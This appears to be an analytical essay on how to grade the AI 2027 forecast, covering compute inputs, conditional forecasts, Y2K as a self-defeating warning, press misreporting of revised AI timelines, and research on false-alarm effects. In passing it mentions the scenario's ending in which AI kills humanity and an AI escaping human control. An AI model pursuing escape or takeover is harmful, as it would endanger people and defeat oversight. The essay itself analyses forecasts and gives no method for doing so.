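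### Computing power and what it bought

A grader can separate *AI 2027* in the same way, with computing power and money as the inputs and AI's abilities as the response. But unlike climate modelers, who don't claim to know future emissions, the *AI 2027* team forecast the inputs as well as the response. If the inputs fall short, the grader should record that as a mistake in the team's forecast.

The forecast of inputs comes mainly from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the story's supplements. Dean expected the world's AI chips to be equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the total at about 20 million in May 2026, when steady growth between Dean's figures implies about 25 million. But Epoch AI's growth chart ends in 2025, so its total may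 have been some months old, and the real stock was probably between a fifth below Dean's forecast and level with it.

Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts that it will use "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 in 2025. The size of the largest training run may be the main exception to this good record on inputs. In February 2026 AI Futures Project guessed, though it was very unsure, that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a year-old OpenAI model.

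Investment is an input because it pays for chips. Revenue also pays for chips, but it is partly a response because it depends on how useful the AI is. Dean made a similar distinction. His forecasts of how many chips the world would have, and who would have them, were fairly independent of the story, but his forecasts of revenue and of how companies would use the chips depended heavily on the story's rapid progress.

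With computing power near its schedule, the slow benchmark scores and low uplift in the February grading suggested that the team had expected too much from each chip. The November estimate, which put reality five months ahead, suggests the opposite. A grader can't turn either result into a single number like the one for climate, because warming is roughly proportional to forcing over the period, whereas AI's abilities have no agreed unit, and in *AI 2027* better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. A grader can still tell which side an error is on, but can't simply divide it out.

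A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's grading quoted Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year, not the forecast 30%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 243-fold gain and the second less than fourfold. Anyone who checked only spending and computing prices would have missed this error and thought the forecasts excellent. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said she was least sure of this part.

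### Two endings and a clause

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Everything before the vote belongs to both endings. If a real committee halted the leading AI that October, the race ending's December 2027 date for superintelligence would be void, but the earlier dates for automated coding (March) and a superhuman AI researcher (August) would still count.

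A grader should treat the race ending of *AI 2027* as its main forecast and give the slowdown ending less weight. *AI 2027* explains that its writers "weren't trying to reach any particular ending" when they wrote the race, whereas they meant the slowdown to be hopeful. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race the only realistic path in the story and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. The story gives no odds for the vote, so praising the writers for whichever ending comes closer would reward them for covering both outcomes.

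A branch added later should be judged from its own publication date. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new version of the story published in January, gives the leading company two rivals only one month behind. In the original, the rivals were three to nine months behind, and the team's February grading put the real gap at zero to two months. The new branch fits that gap better, but it is a 2026 forecast and doesn't make the 2025 one more accurate.

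A slowdown would count against the original story, because its writers offered it as their best guess about what would happen, including in politics. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the team starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 because this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". One reason it gives is that major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had built an automated research engineer. If governments stopped frontier training in February 2027, that claim would be wrong and the story's dates would be misses. But those misses would come from a political error and wouldn't show how fast the technology could have moved.

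The later forecasts differ because, since August 2026, they have assumed the fastest technically feasible progress. Lifland and colleagues thought this more informative than guessing at the odds of each possible slowdown. Before then, their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for government intervention, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 similarly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

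In the same November post, Lifland and colleagues urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement like the one in Plan A. They are therefore campaigning to make the condition of their own forecast fail. So are the roughly one thousand employees of AI companies whose July appeal Choussat and Khoja (2026) describe in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. This is not dishonest. A doctor who predicts a heart attack unless the patient stops smoking also hopes the patient will stop.

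How much a slowdown excuses a missed forecast should depend on its size. A treaty that stopped frontier training for most of 2027 would void the November forecast. A two-month pause at one company would not, though a grader could reasonably move the deadline to the end of February 2028. For a slowdown of intermediate size, such as one caused by a limit on computing power, the grader could calculate a corrected date with the team's August model, which now simulates how such limits affect the training of the leading AI. The grader should use the version published before the limit.

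The exact wording matters if investors stop paying for data centers. A financial crash isn't a deliberate slowdown, so the November forecast would still count. Under the August wording, the writers could argue that AI was no longer moving as fast as technically feasible.

Voiding forecasts when governments slow AI development can also distort a forecaster's record. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher is technically possible by the end of 2027 in 60 of 100 imagined worlds. In 30 of those 60, rapid progress alarms governments and they stop it. They never intervene in the other 40, where progress is slow. The AI therefore arrives in 30 of the 70 worlds without a slowdown, or 43%. A forecaster who said 60% was right about the technology but will seem overconfident, because voiding removes only worlds where the AI was technically possible.

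### Warnings that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1936 that a public prediction can change the events it concerns. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the idea and workers organized, which Merton thought slowed the process Marx had predicted. Merton later called this a "suicidal prophecy", the opposite of a self-fulfilling one. A warning is self-defeating when people act on it and prevent the harm, which makes the warning look wrong.

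The economist Brian Arthur wrote a parable about this in *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000). A German town hears a rumor that the year 1000 will bring rats, and it spends heavily on rat preventers. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they spent all that money on rats that never came. But they would have seen no rats whether the preventers had worked or there had never been a danger.

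Most warnings leave out the words "if nobody acts". A grader who adds them can treat the warning as a conditional forecast and score it only where nobody acted.

### The Year 2000 problem

Arthur's target was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared far more than faults in accounting software. Project Syndicate's *Y2K Worries* warned before the date that payment and transport systems might fail and security installations malfunction. Others feared that chips inside lifts and navigation equipment would fail together and cause severe economic damage.

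Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates that Australia spent A$12 billion on Y2K and that the world spent as much as US$500 billion. He suspects the Australian total is too high, since the federal government's program cost A$544 million. The research company IDC estimated that exaggerating the problem had wasted US$70 billion.

Very little went wrong. The most serious failure that Australia or New Zealand reported was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of service for a few days.

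John Koskinen, who ran the American Y2K preparations, said shortly afterwards that the world as we knew it would have ended if people had done no more than they had by early 1998. The outcome in the United States can't test that forecast, because people there did much more. Italy came closer to meeting the condition. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and only critical systems got much attention. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Eastern Europe did even less to prepare. Quiggin reports that none of these places had serious trouble, and that unprepared schools and small businesses in richer countries had few problems either.

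Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton in the *New Zealand Herald* that such comparisons were flawed because countries like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. This objection is fair for Vietnam but weak for Italy. Quiggin adds that, among countries with many computers, those with the oldest ones should have suffered most.

Another defense is that Italy benefited from repairs that American companies had already made. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited too. This doesn't fully answer the defense, because somebody had to make the repairs before a bank in Milan could buy the corrected software. The comparison is good evidence that checking every device was a waste, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if nobody anywhere had fixed anything.

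Some evidence was also available before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which would leave about twice as many for 2000. Quiggin found no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so by that estimate none should have been expected in 2000 either. However, the American government's final report cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches before the new year, almost all of them unnoticed by the public. The bug was real and widespread, but companies could usually fix it after it appeared.

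The fairest verdict on Y2K is that people prevented some real failures, but the warnings of general collapse were a false alarm. Quiggin reaches a similar conclusion in *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, though he had argued in print in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. He found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and hardly anyone who had changed their mind. The officials who declared success were judging their own work, and Australia's official account ran to 17 pages without comparing costs and benefits.

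### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

Better evidence could settle more of these disputes. The table applies the same tests to Y2K and to a future slowdown of AI.

| Evidence that a warning was sound | Y2K | A slowdown of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody traced how the harm would happen | Strong for single programs, since engineers could set a clock forward and watch them fail; weak for a general collapse | Researchers reproduce the dangerous behavior in a test and find what stops it |
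| There were near misses | Many glitches, nearly all minor | Incidents that came close to serious harm before the slowdown |
| The harm occurred where nobody acted | Hardly at all | Companies or countries outside the agreement get into trouble |

Places where nobody acted usually provide the best evidence of whether action prevented a harm, but they may not help much with AI. Companies outside an agreement would probably have fewer chips, so their slow progress wouldn't show that the leaders would also have been slow without it. And if an AI anywhere escaped human control, countries that had taken precautions might suffer as much as those that hadn't.

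Critics can object that this makes a warning impossible to refute, because its defenders can say it was right if disaster comes and that the precautions worked if it doesn't. Quiggin thinks this is partly why so few officials opposed the Y2K spending, since anyone who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs if the New Year passed without trouble.

But a quiet outcome is still evidence against a warning, even after people have acted. Suppose a reader thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 90% when nobody acts and 20% when people take precautions. If it is unsound, there will be no disaster either way. After a quiet year with precautions, the chance that the warning was sound is

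(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

Without precautions, the 0.8 becomes 0.1 and the answer is about 9%. The reader should lose a little confidence in the warning if precautions were taken, and most of it if they were not. A quiet year does not make the warning more credible in either case.

The calculation also depends on precautions that could have worked. If AI companies sign a pledge in 2027 but go on training as before, the risk stays near 90% and the pledge is no excuse for a missed forecast. Dean's forecast of computing power offers a partial check. If the leading companies keep using as many chips for research and training as he predicted, it will be hard to argue that a slowdown is the reason superintelligence didn't arrive.

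## How a revised forecast becomes a public miss

In January 2026, about a year before the main events of *AI 2027* were due, several news outlets reported that its lead author had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. None of the scenario's claims about 2027 could have failed yet. He and his co-authors had only moved their own forecasts to later dates, but anyone who saw the headlines could easily conclude that the scenario had already been wrong.

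### From the forecast to the headlines

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on X in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030" when people asked about AGI. At the end of December, his team released a new forecasting model with later dates.

By then many people already thought AI was slowing down. Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced much of the AI world in early 2025 that AGI was close, and that opinion swung back even further in the second half of the year. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of MIT Technology Review interviews from December 2025, mentions talk of an AI bubble and the disappointing release of GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 had the best benchmark scores yet, but many users felt it was a step backward.

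eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) appeared on 7 January and called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The Guardian's headline had a leading expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror's promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". A forecaster who changes a date doesn't delay anything, any more than a meteorologist delays the rain. But "delay" makes a new estimate sound like a missed appointment.

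The Independent's headline, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, left out a condition that the article included. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, had said that AI could be the last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe. He also called the likelihood of that outcome an open question and disagreed with the timeline in *AI 2027*.

The Independent's article then quoted Kokotajlo's November post as his explanation of the December model. The post said his team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The article included this sentence but still measured the delay from 2027.

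The version in the business magazine Inc was much less accurate. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI has just automated coding by then, and it kills humanity in 2030, in only one of the two endings. Sheridan also wrote as if Kokotajlo had changed his mind when he said he was uncertain whether AI would destroy humanity, although Kokotajlo's team had published an ending in which people survive. Anyone who relies on the Inc article will count a false alarm in May 2027, three years before the scenario's date for extinction.

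### What the authors disputed

The AI Futures Project answered with a correction that sorted the mistakes by type and named the outlets.

| Mistake | Outlets named in the correction |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors were confident about 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with the output of the new model | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
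| Implying that a result based on Eli Lifland's settings was Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with the new medians that Kokotajlo had posted himself. Both comparisons exaggerated the delay, because the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

The Independent and Inc both gave 2034 as the year for superintelligence. The date seems to have come from the new model's website, where the default settings showed a result based on the assumptions of Lifland, the more cautious of the two forecasters, as a note in the corner of the page explained. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was December 2030.

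The 2034 date for superintelligence wasn't really Lifland's forecast either, because his median for AGI was January 2035 and superintelligence can hardly come before AGI. He had adjusted the model's results by hand, partly because the model left out the automation of hardware research, which made its last stages too slow.

The website also showed the result of a run with every setting at its median, which can differ a lot from the median result of many simulations. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median settings takes four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, so the median for the whole project is ten years.

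The correction is slightly unfair to The Independent, which attributed 2034 to the model and reported Kokotajlo's "around 2030" separately, but didn't explain why the dates were four years apart. The correction should also have listed Inc under that mistake, because Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo himself "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034".

### How far the authors were to blame

AI 2027 had a year in its title and gave predictive accuracy as its goal. It kept that title after Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median forecast for AGI to 2028. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten at the launch that the year stayed because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change". The title now named a year by which Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably not have arrived.

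Journalists had some warning of this. On 22 November 2025, more than a month before the January articles, *AI 2027* added its note about modal years and medians to the foreword. It linked its description of the medians, "somewhat longer", to a tutorial on skewed histograms, which was unlikely to help a reporter who wanted a date.

The AI Futures Project conceded that the comparison was "tricky" because the team had not reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. The easiest figures to find were an old mode and a new model result, so a reporter in a hurry was likely to make the wrong comparison. The team said other readers had been confused too, and it later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

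So the authors share the blame for the exaggerated delay, but they never predicted that the world would end in April 2027.

The mistake kept spreading after the correction. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) reported on a small AI news site in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, since the medians were 2028 and December 2030. Voss also wrote AGI in place of superintelligence and presented one result from a model as Kokotajlo's own median. By October the team had moved its forecasts earlier twice, in April and August. Kokotajlo and colleagues had subtitled the April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

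### The return to 2027

Four weeks after Voss's article, Lifland and colleagues published the largest of these revisions under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", appeared on a large Chinese news site two days later. It opens with Kokotajlo's reaction on X, where he said he felt fear, sadness and anger. But most of the text is careful. It reports the condition about a slowdown and gives the confidence interval for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. It also notes that METR was guessing when it credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the public version of METR's report leaves out some of the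 evidence.

A summary attached to the article still wrongly states that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier. Five months was the estimated gap between the real acceleration and the one in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by more than that, since in August he had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered the news on 19 November for Defense One, an American military news site. The headline says that superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as next year, which is more cautious than the Daily Mirror's "exactly". But METR had studied how fast AI was improving at AI research, which doesn't settle how soon superintelligence would follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that many people with later timelines expect a long gap between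 automated AI research and superintelligence, because AI companies would still need data from other fields, and that METR's report contains no evidence about that gap.

Two articles can't show whether the return to 2027 got more or less attention than the delay. Like January's, their headlines present a new forecast as an expert admitting a mistake.

Well-informed writers also reduce forecasts to a single date. The November update gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli quoted the range accurately, then wrote that "in short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, similarly introduced a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil by writing that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Those dates are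 13 years apart, but the two men agreed that they did not differ hugely on the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Kokotajlo put above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors will find it harder to complain about the headlines. In January they could fairly reply that, when they published the scenario, they had not thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027. But since November they have thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and their own title leaves out the condition about a slowdown. They could still correctly point out that likely events often fail to happen, but that is unlikely to make headlines.

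### Why early dates get noticed

Many forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, including the researchers whose median date for solving a famous mathematics problem was about 2054. Few people could name any of them. One explanation is that a survey median isn't attributed to any one person, while *AI 2027* has five named authors and a website.

The timing of a miss also affects its press coverage. When a forecast's date is too early, journalists know in advance when to check it, and an editor can plan an article about *AI 2027* for New Year's Day 2028. A forecast that is too slow fails when something impressive happens on a day nobody expected. Reporters then write about the achievement, and an article about the people who thought it would take another 28 years has to compete with that news.

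AI forecasts with early dates also tend to predict a catastrophe. "The world hasn't ended" is an appealing story, and it lets readers feel wiser than the experts. An economist's underestimate of AI companies' revenue is a less appealing story because it frightened nobody.

These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require a count of the coverage. The Defense One headline is weak evidence against a simple rule based on direction, since someone who had been "seriously wrong" by predicting too slow a pace made the news by admitting it. Fame may matter more than direction. Kokotajlo was little known when, by his team's rough reconstruction, his median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, a far bigger change than the one newspapers reported in 2026.

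### The argument over crying wolf

People who worry about AI have argued for years about what a missed date would do to their credibility. They predict how audiences will behave mostly from experience and analogy, and they have not measured anyone's trust.

In 2023, when many leading scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction, some people in AI safety feared that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would spend those years enjoying AI's benefits and dealing with its ordinary harms. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, much as *The Limits to Growth* does to its critics. Politicians who had risked supporting the cause would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached.

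Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that few people would laugh at the warnings. Progress since 2023 supports their prediction about AI's abilities, but it is less certain that few people would laugh, because someone who uses a powerful AI every day without coming to harm may well become less afraid of the next one.

While moderating a panel in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were already starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems that didn't end the world. Roose talks to many people in the industry and may be right, but his remark was a personal observation rather than a survey finding.

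Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that exaggerated warnings could lead to a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and made governments eager to get hold of the technology. He still wants much more work on AI safety and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

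Marcus's case depends on the forecasts having been badly wrong. When Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened, Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty", which puts the odds closer to even. Marcus then made his own dated prediction, with less hedging, that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

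A different proposal, raised in a 2025 online discussion among AI safety researchers, was that people who had become worried because of *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* should calm down and think again if the world looked much the same in 2028. The reasoning was about how forecasts spread. Suppose five careful forecasters expect AGI in 2028, 2031, 2035, 2040 and 2050, and only the first forecast becomes a popular video. If AGI arrives in 2035, the third forecaster will have been exactly right, but most of the public will remember the failed 2028 forecast.

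Some of the researchers accepted that the earliest dates get too much attention, but saw a reason to emphasize them. If AI might become dangerous within three years, governments have to act now, whereas a danger 20 years away leaves time to prepare. That is a good reason to plan around early dates, but it doesn't make them more likely. In any case, AI has changed so much since 2025 that the condition for calming down will probably not be met.

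Defenders of the warnings reply more directly that very few specific predictions of an AI catastrophe have failed. Calls to regulate or pause AI above a certain level of computing power, which critics often cite, are proposed precautions rather than predictions of disaster without them. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of its model GPT-2, but the company was concerned about misuse such as disinformation. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043.

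The evidence for this reply is thin. One defender asked on Twitter for specific predictions that had failed and received none that met a deliberately high standard, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic. Some of the movement's best-known members have also avoided failed predictions by never giving dates, which outsiders may reasonably find no more convincing than a miss. *AI 2027* did give dates, but the important ones haven't passed yet.

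At the low point in late 2025, MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said their timelines had become slightly longer over the past year, but the setbacks had not persuaded them to give up. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people used to think AGI was many decades away and now mostly expect it within 20 years, so a delay of a year or two changes little.

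But these are some of the most committed people in the field, so their confidence doesn't show how a missed date affects anyone else. At least two White House officials had already declared the idea of imminent AGI wrong. Russell's point is logically sound, since a danger can be serious without being close, but it is harder to get across when the most widely read account of that danger has a year in its title.

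After the November update, Mowshowitz wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important." He worried that some readers were overreacting and treating 2027 as the expected date, and he advised people to have plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. This is good advice for someone who can follow the evidence about AI research. But most people can't judge METR's report for themselves, and whether earlier warnings came true is one of the few things they can check.

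## What false alarms do to public trust in other hazards

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms reduce people's trust in later warnings or their willingness to act on them. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, which are frequent and often wrong. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019).

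The studies disagree, partly because they measure different outcomes. Some measure stated trust, which is how reliable people say a forecaster is. Others measure intended action, which is what people expect to do after the next warning, or actual action, which is what they do when it comes. Someone might tell an interviewer that tornado warnings are useless and still go down to the basement when the siren sounds, because ten minutes there is little trouble, while a neighbour who thinks highly of the forecasters might not take shelter.

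### Salting roads and buying protection

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled how many false alarms each person got in a game about icy roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in full. The players were 388 students at the University of Washington, and the analysis covers 354 of them. Each student managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students got a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, while a control group got only the forecast.

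Salting pays if the chance of frost is at least 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. The computer used that threshold to advise one group, and a threshold of 10%, 30% or 40% for the others.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without that advice | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
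| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' decisions with those of the control group, and a score of 1 means that the advice made no difference.

Even the most profitable advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. When a harm costs much more than the precaution, it makes sense to act even when the harm is fairly unlikely, so a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms.

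Trust rose as false alarms became rarer. It was 0.43 points higher on the six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation, at the lowest false alarm rate than at the highest. The 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms and the highest trust, but students given that threshold followed the advice no more often than would be expected from chance agreement with the control group. LeClerc suggests that freezing nights without a warning put them off.

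Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions among students who saw only the advice. However, the change lowered the false-alarm rate by only four percentage points, and no group had a system that was usually right. Telling students the probability of frost helped more than raising the threshold. In an earlier version of the game, where almost 60% of the advice to salt was wrong, students followed the advice for about three nights on average before giving up on it.

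An online experiment with members of the British public used a wider range of error rates. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave participants 500 points in each of ten seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group's forecasts had a 47% chance of a false alarm, compared with 14% for a group with accurate forecasts. Everyone received accurate forecasts in the tenth season.

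Participants who were used to false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. The study's design makes it hard to explain this as anything other than a cry-wolf effect. But the effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast, and these participants still paid more when the stated danger was higher.

### Farmers who stopped answering the phone

The largest experiment, reported in *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025), began with games for 1,212 coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka. In one round, a farmer advised an imaginary tea seller, who sells more in the rain, which of two villages to visit. One village might have a 60% chance of rain and the other 90%. The farmer staked one to five points on the choice, and a random draw weighted by the forecast probability decided the weather.

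Farmers normally chose the better forecast 87.5% of the time. After a round in which the forecast weather didn't arrive, they chose it about three percentage points less often and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less than their usual 4.2. This was a mistake, because a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten, and a failure in one round of the game gave no information about the next. Surendra and colleagues also report in their abstract that farmers who experienced false alarms offered less money for a real forecast service, but don't say how much less.

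The researchers then set up such a service with the Coffee Board of India. From April 2024 they phoned farmers with a rain forecast every five days, and the study covers 27,120 farmers. Nobody could know in advance which forecasts would fail, so the researchers treated the failures as random. Farmers answered about 61% of calls after correct forecasts. After a forecast of rain that never came, that share was 4.5 percentage points lower, a drop of around 7%. The paper's introduction gives a drop of 15%, but that figure matches a calculation that compares different farmers. The smaller figure is more convincing because it compares each farmer's calls with the same farmer's other calls, which removes lasting differences between people.

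If some rain fell but less than forecast, the drop was only about one percentage point. False alarms put off farmers more when they had more to lose, either because they had no working irrigation or because they grew arabica, the coffee variety more sensitive to weather.

Early mistakes mattered most. Farmers whose first five forecasts were all correct reacted about a third less to later false alarms. Surendra and colleagues had expected something like this from a simple model of trust:

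new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × result

Each forecast's result is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the weight w given to that result shrinks as forecasts accumulate. If w is 0.2 for the first forecast, an error cuts trust from 0.5 to 0.4. If w has fallen to 0.02 by the tenth, an error cuts trust from 0.5 to 0.49.

The researchers also surveyed about 600 of the farmers by phone. After a false alarm, the share who had relied on the service for a farming decision in the past month was 14.5 points lower, down from 54%. Stated trust in the service was three points lower, well within the margin of error. It was 12 points lower when the researchers also counted forecasts of too much rain as false alarms, but that result was only marginally significant.

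The answers about farming decisions need some caution. They covered a whole month, and the failed forecast was only days old, so it can't have changed much of what farmers had done. It may have changed what they remembered, or how much credit they gave the service. The phone records don't have this problem, but they show only whether farmers answered calls, not whether they protected their crops.

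### Why the tornado studies disagree

Outside experiments, researchers have to compare people who have lived with different numbers of false alarms. For tornadoes they usually start from the official false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared false-alarm ratios with tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after they allowed for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of the warning. This is some of the most worrying evidence for a cry-wolf effect because casualty records don't depend on what people remember or want an interviewer to think. But it is indirect, since the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with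 many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. For example, hills and trees could make tornadoes harder for forecasters to confirm and for residents to see.

Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how often they thought tornado warnings failed. Those who perceived more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. The study measured stated trust and intended action. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already distrust government forecasters may remember more of their failures.

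For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone, usually within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone sheltered rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

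Those same people didn't seem to know how often warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The official false alarm ratio did not predict the perceived one once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether people acted. So if false alarms made people less likely to shelter, it wasn't because they were tracking how often the alarms occurred.

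People may learn from warnings even if they can't put a number on the experience. But the result could also reflect which places were studied. The 804 people lived near only 17 weather events, so a few unusual counties could have produced much of the pattern. The official ratio also included the year of the event. If a county's latest warning was a false alarm, it raised the county's ratio and also gave residents less reason to shelter, because no tornado appeared. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the finding. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and the sample had too many women and older people.

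Lim and colleagues found no such link in a larger study. In 2016, they surveyed 4,162 adults online in the southeastern United States, including about a thousand residents of mobile homes, who are especially vulnerable to tornadoes. Neither the official false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had acted on a warning. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to have acted.

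That last result may arise because people who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false alarms and also respond more often. The official ratio may have shown no effect because it was so high. It averaged about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been a false alarm. Comparing places where nearly all warnings fail can't show what would happen if most of them were right.

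| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's perceptions | Stated trust and intended action | Less of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Action people reported | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's perceptions | Action people reported | No clear difference |
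| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Action people reported | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | People's perceptions | Action people reported | More action |

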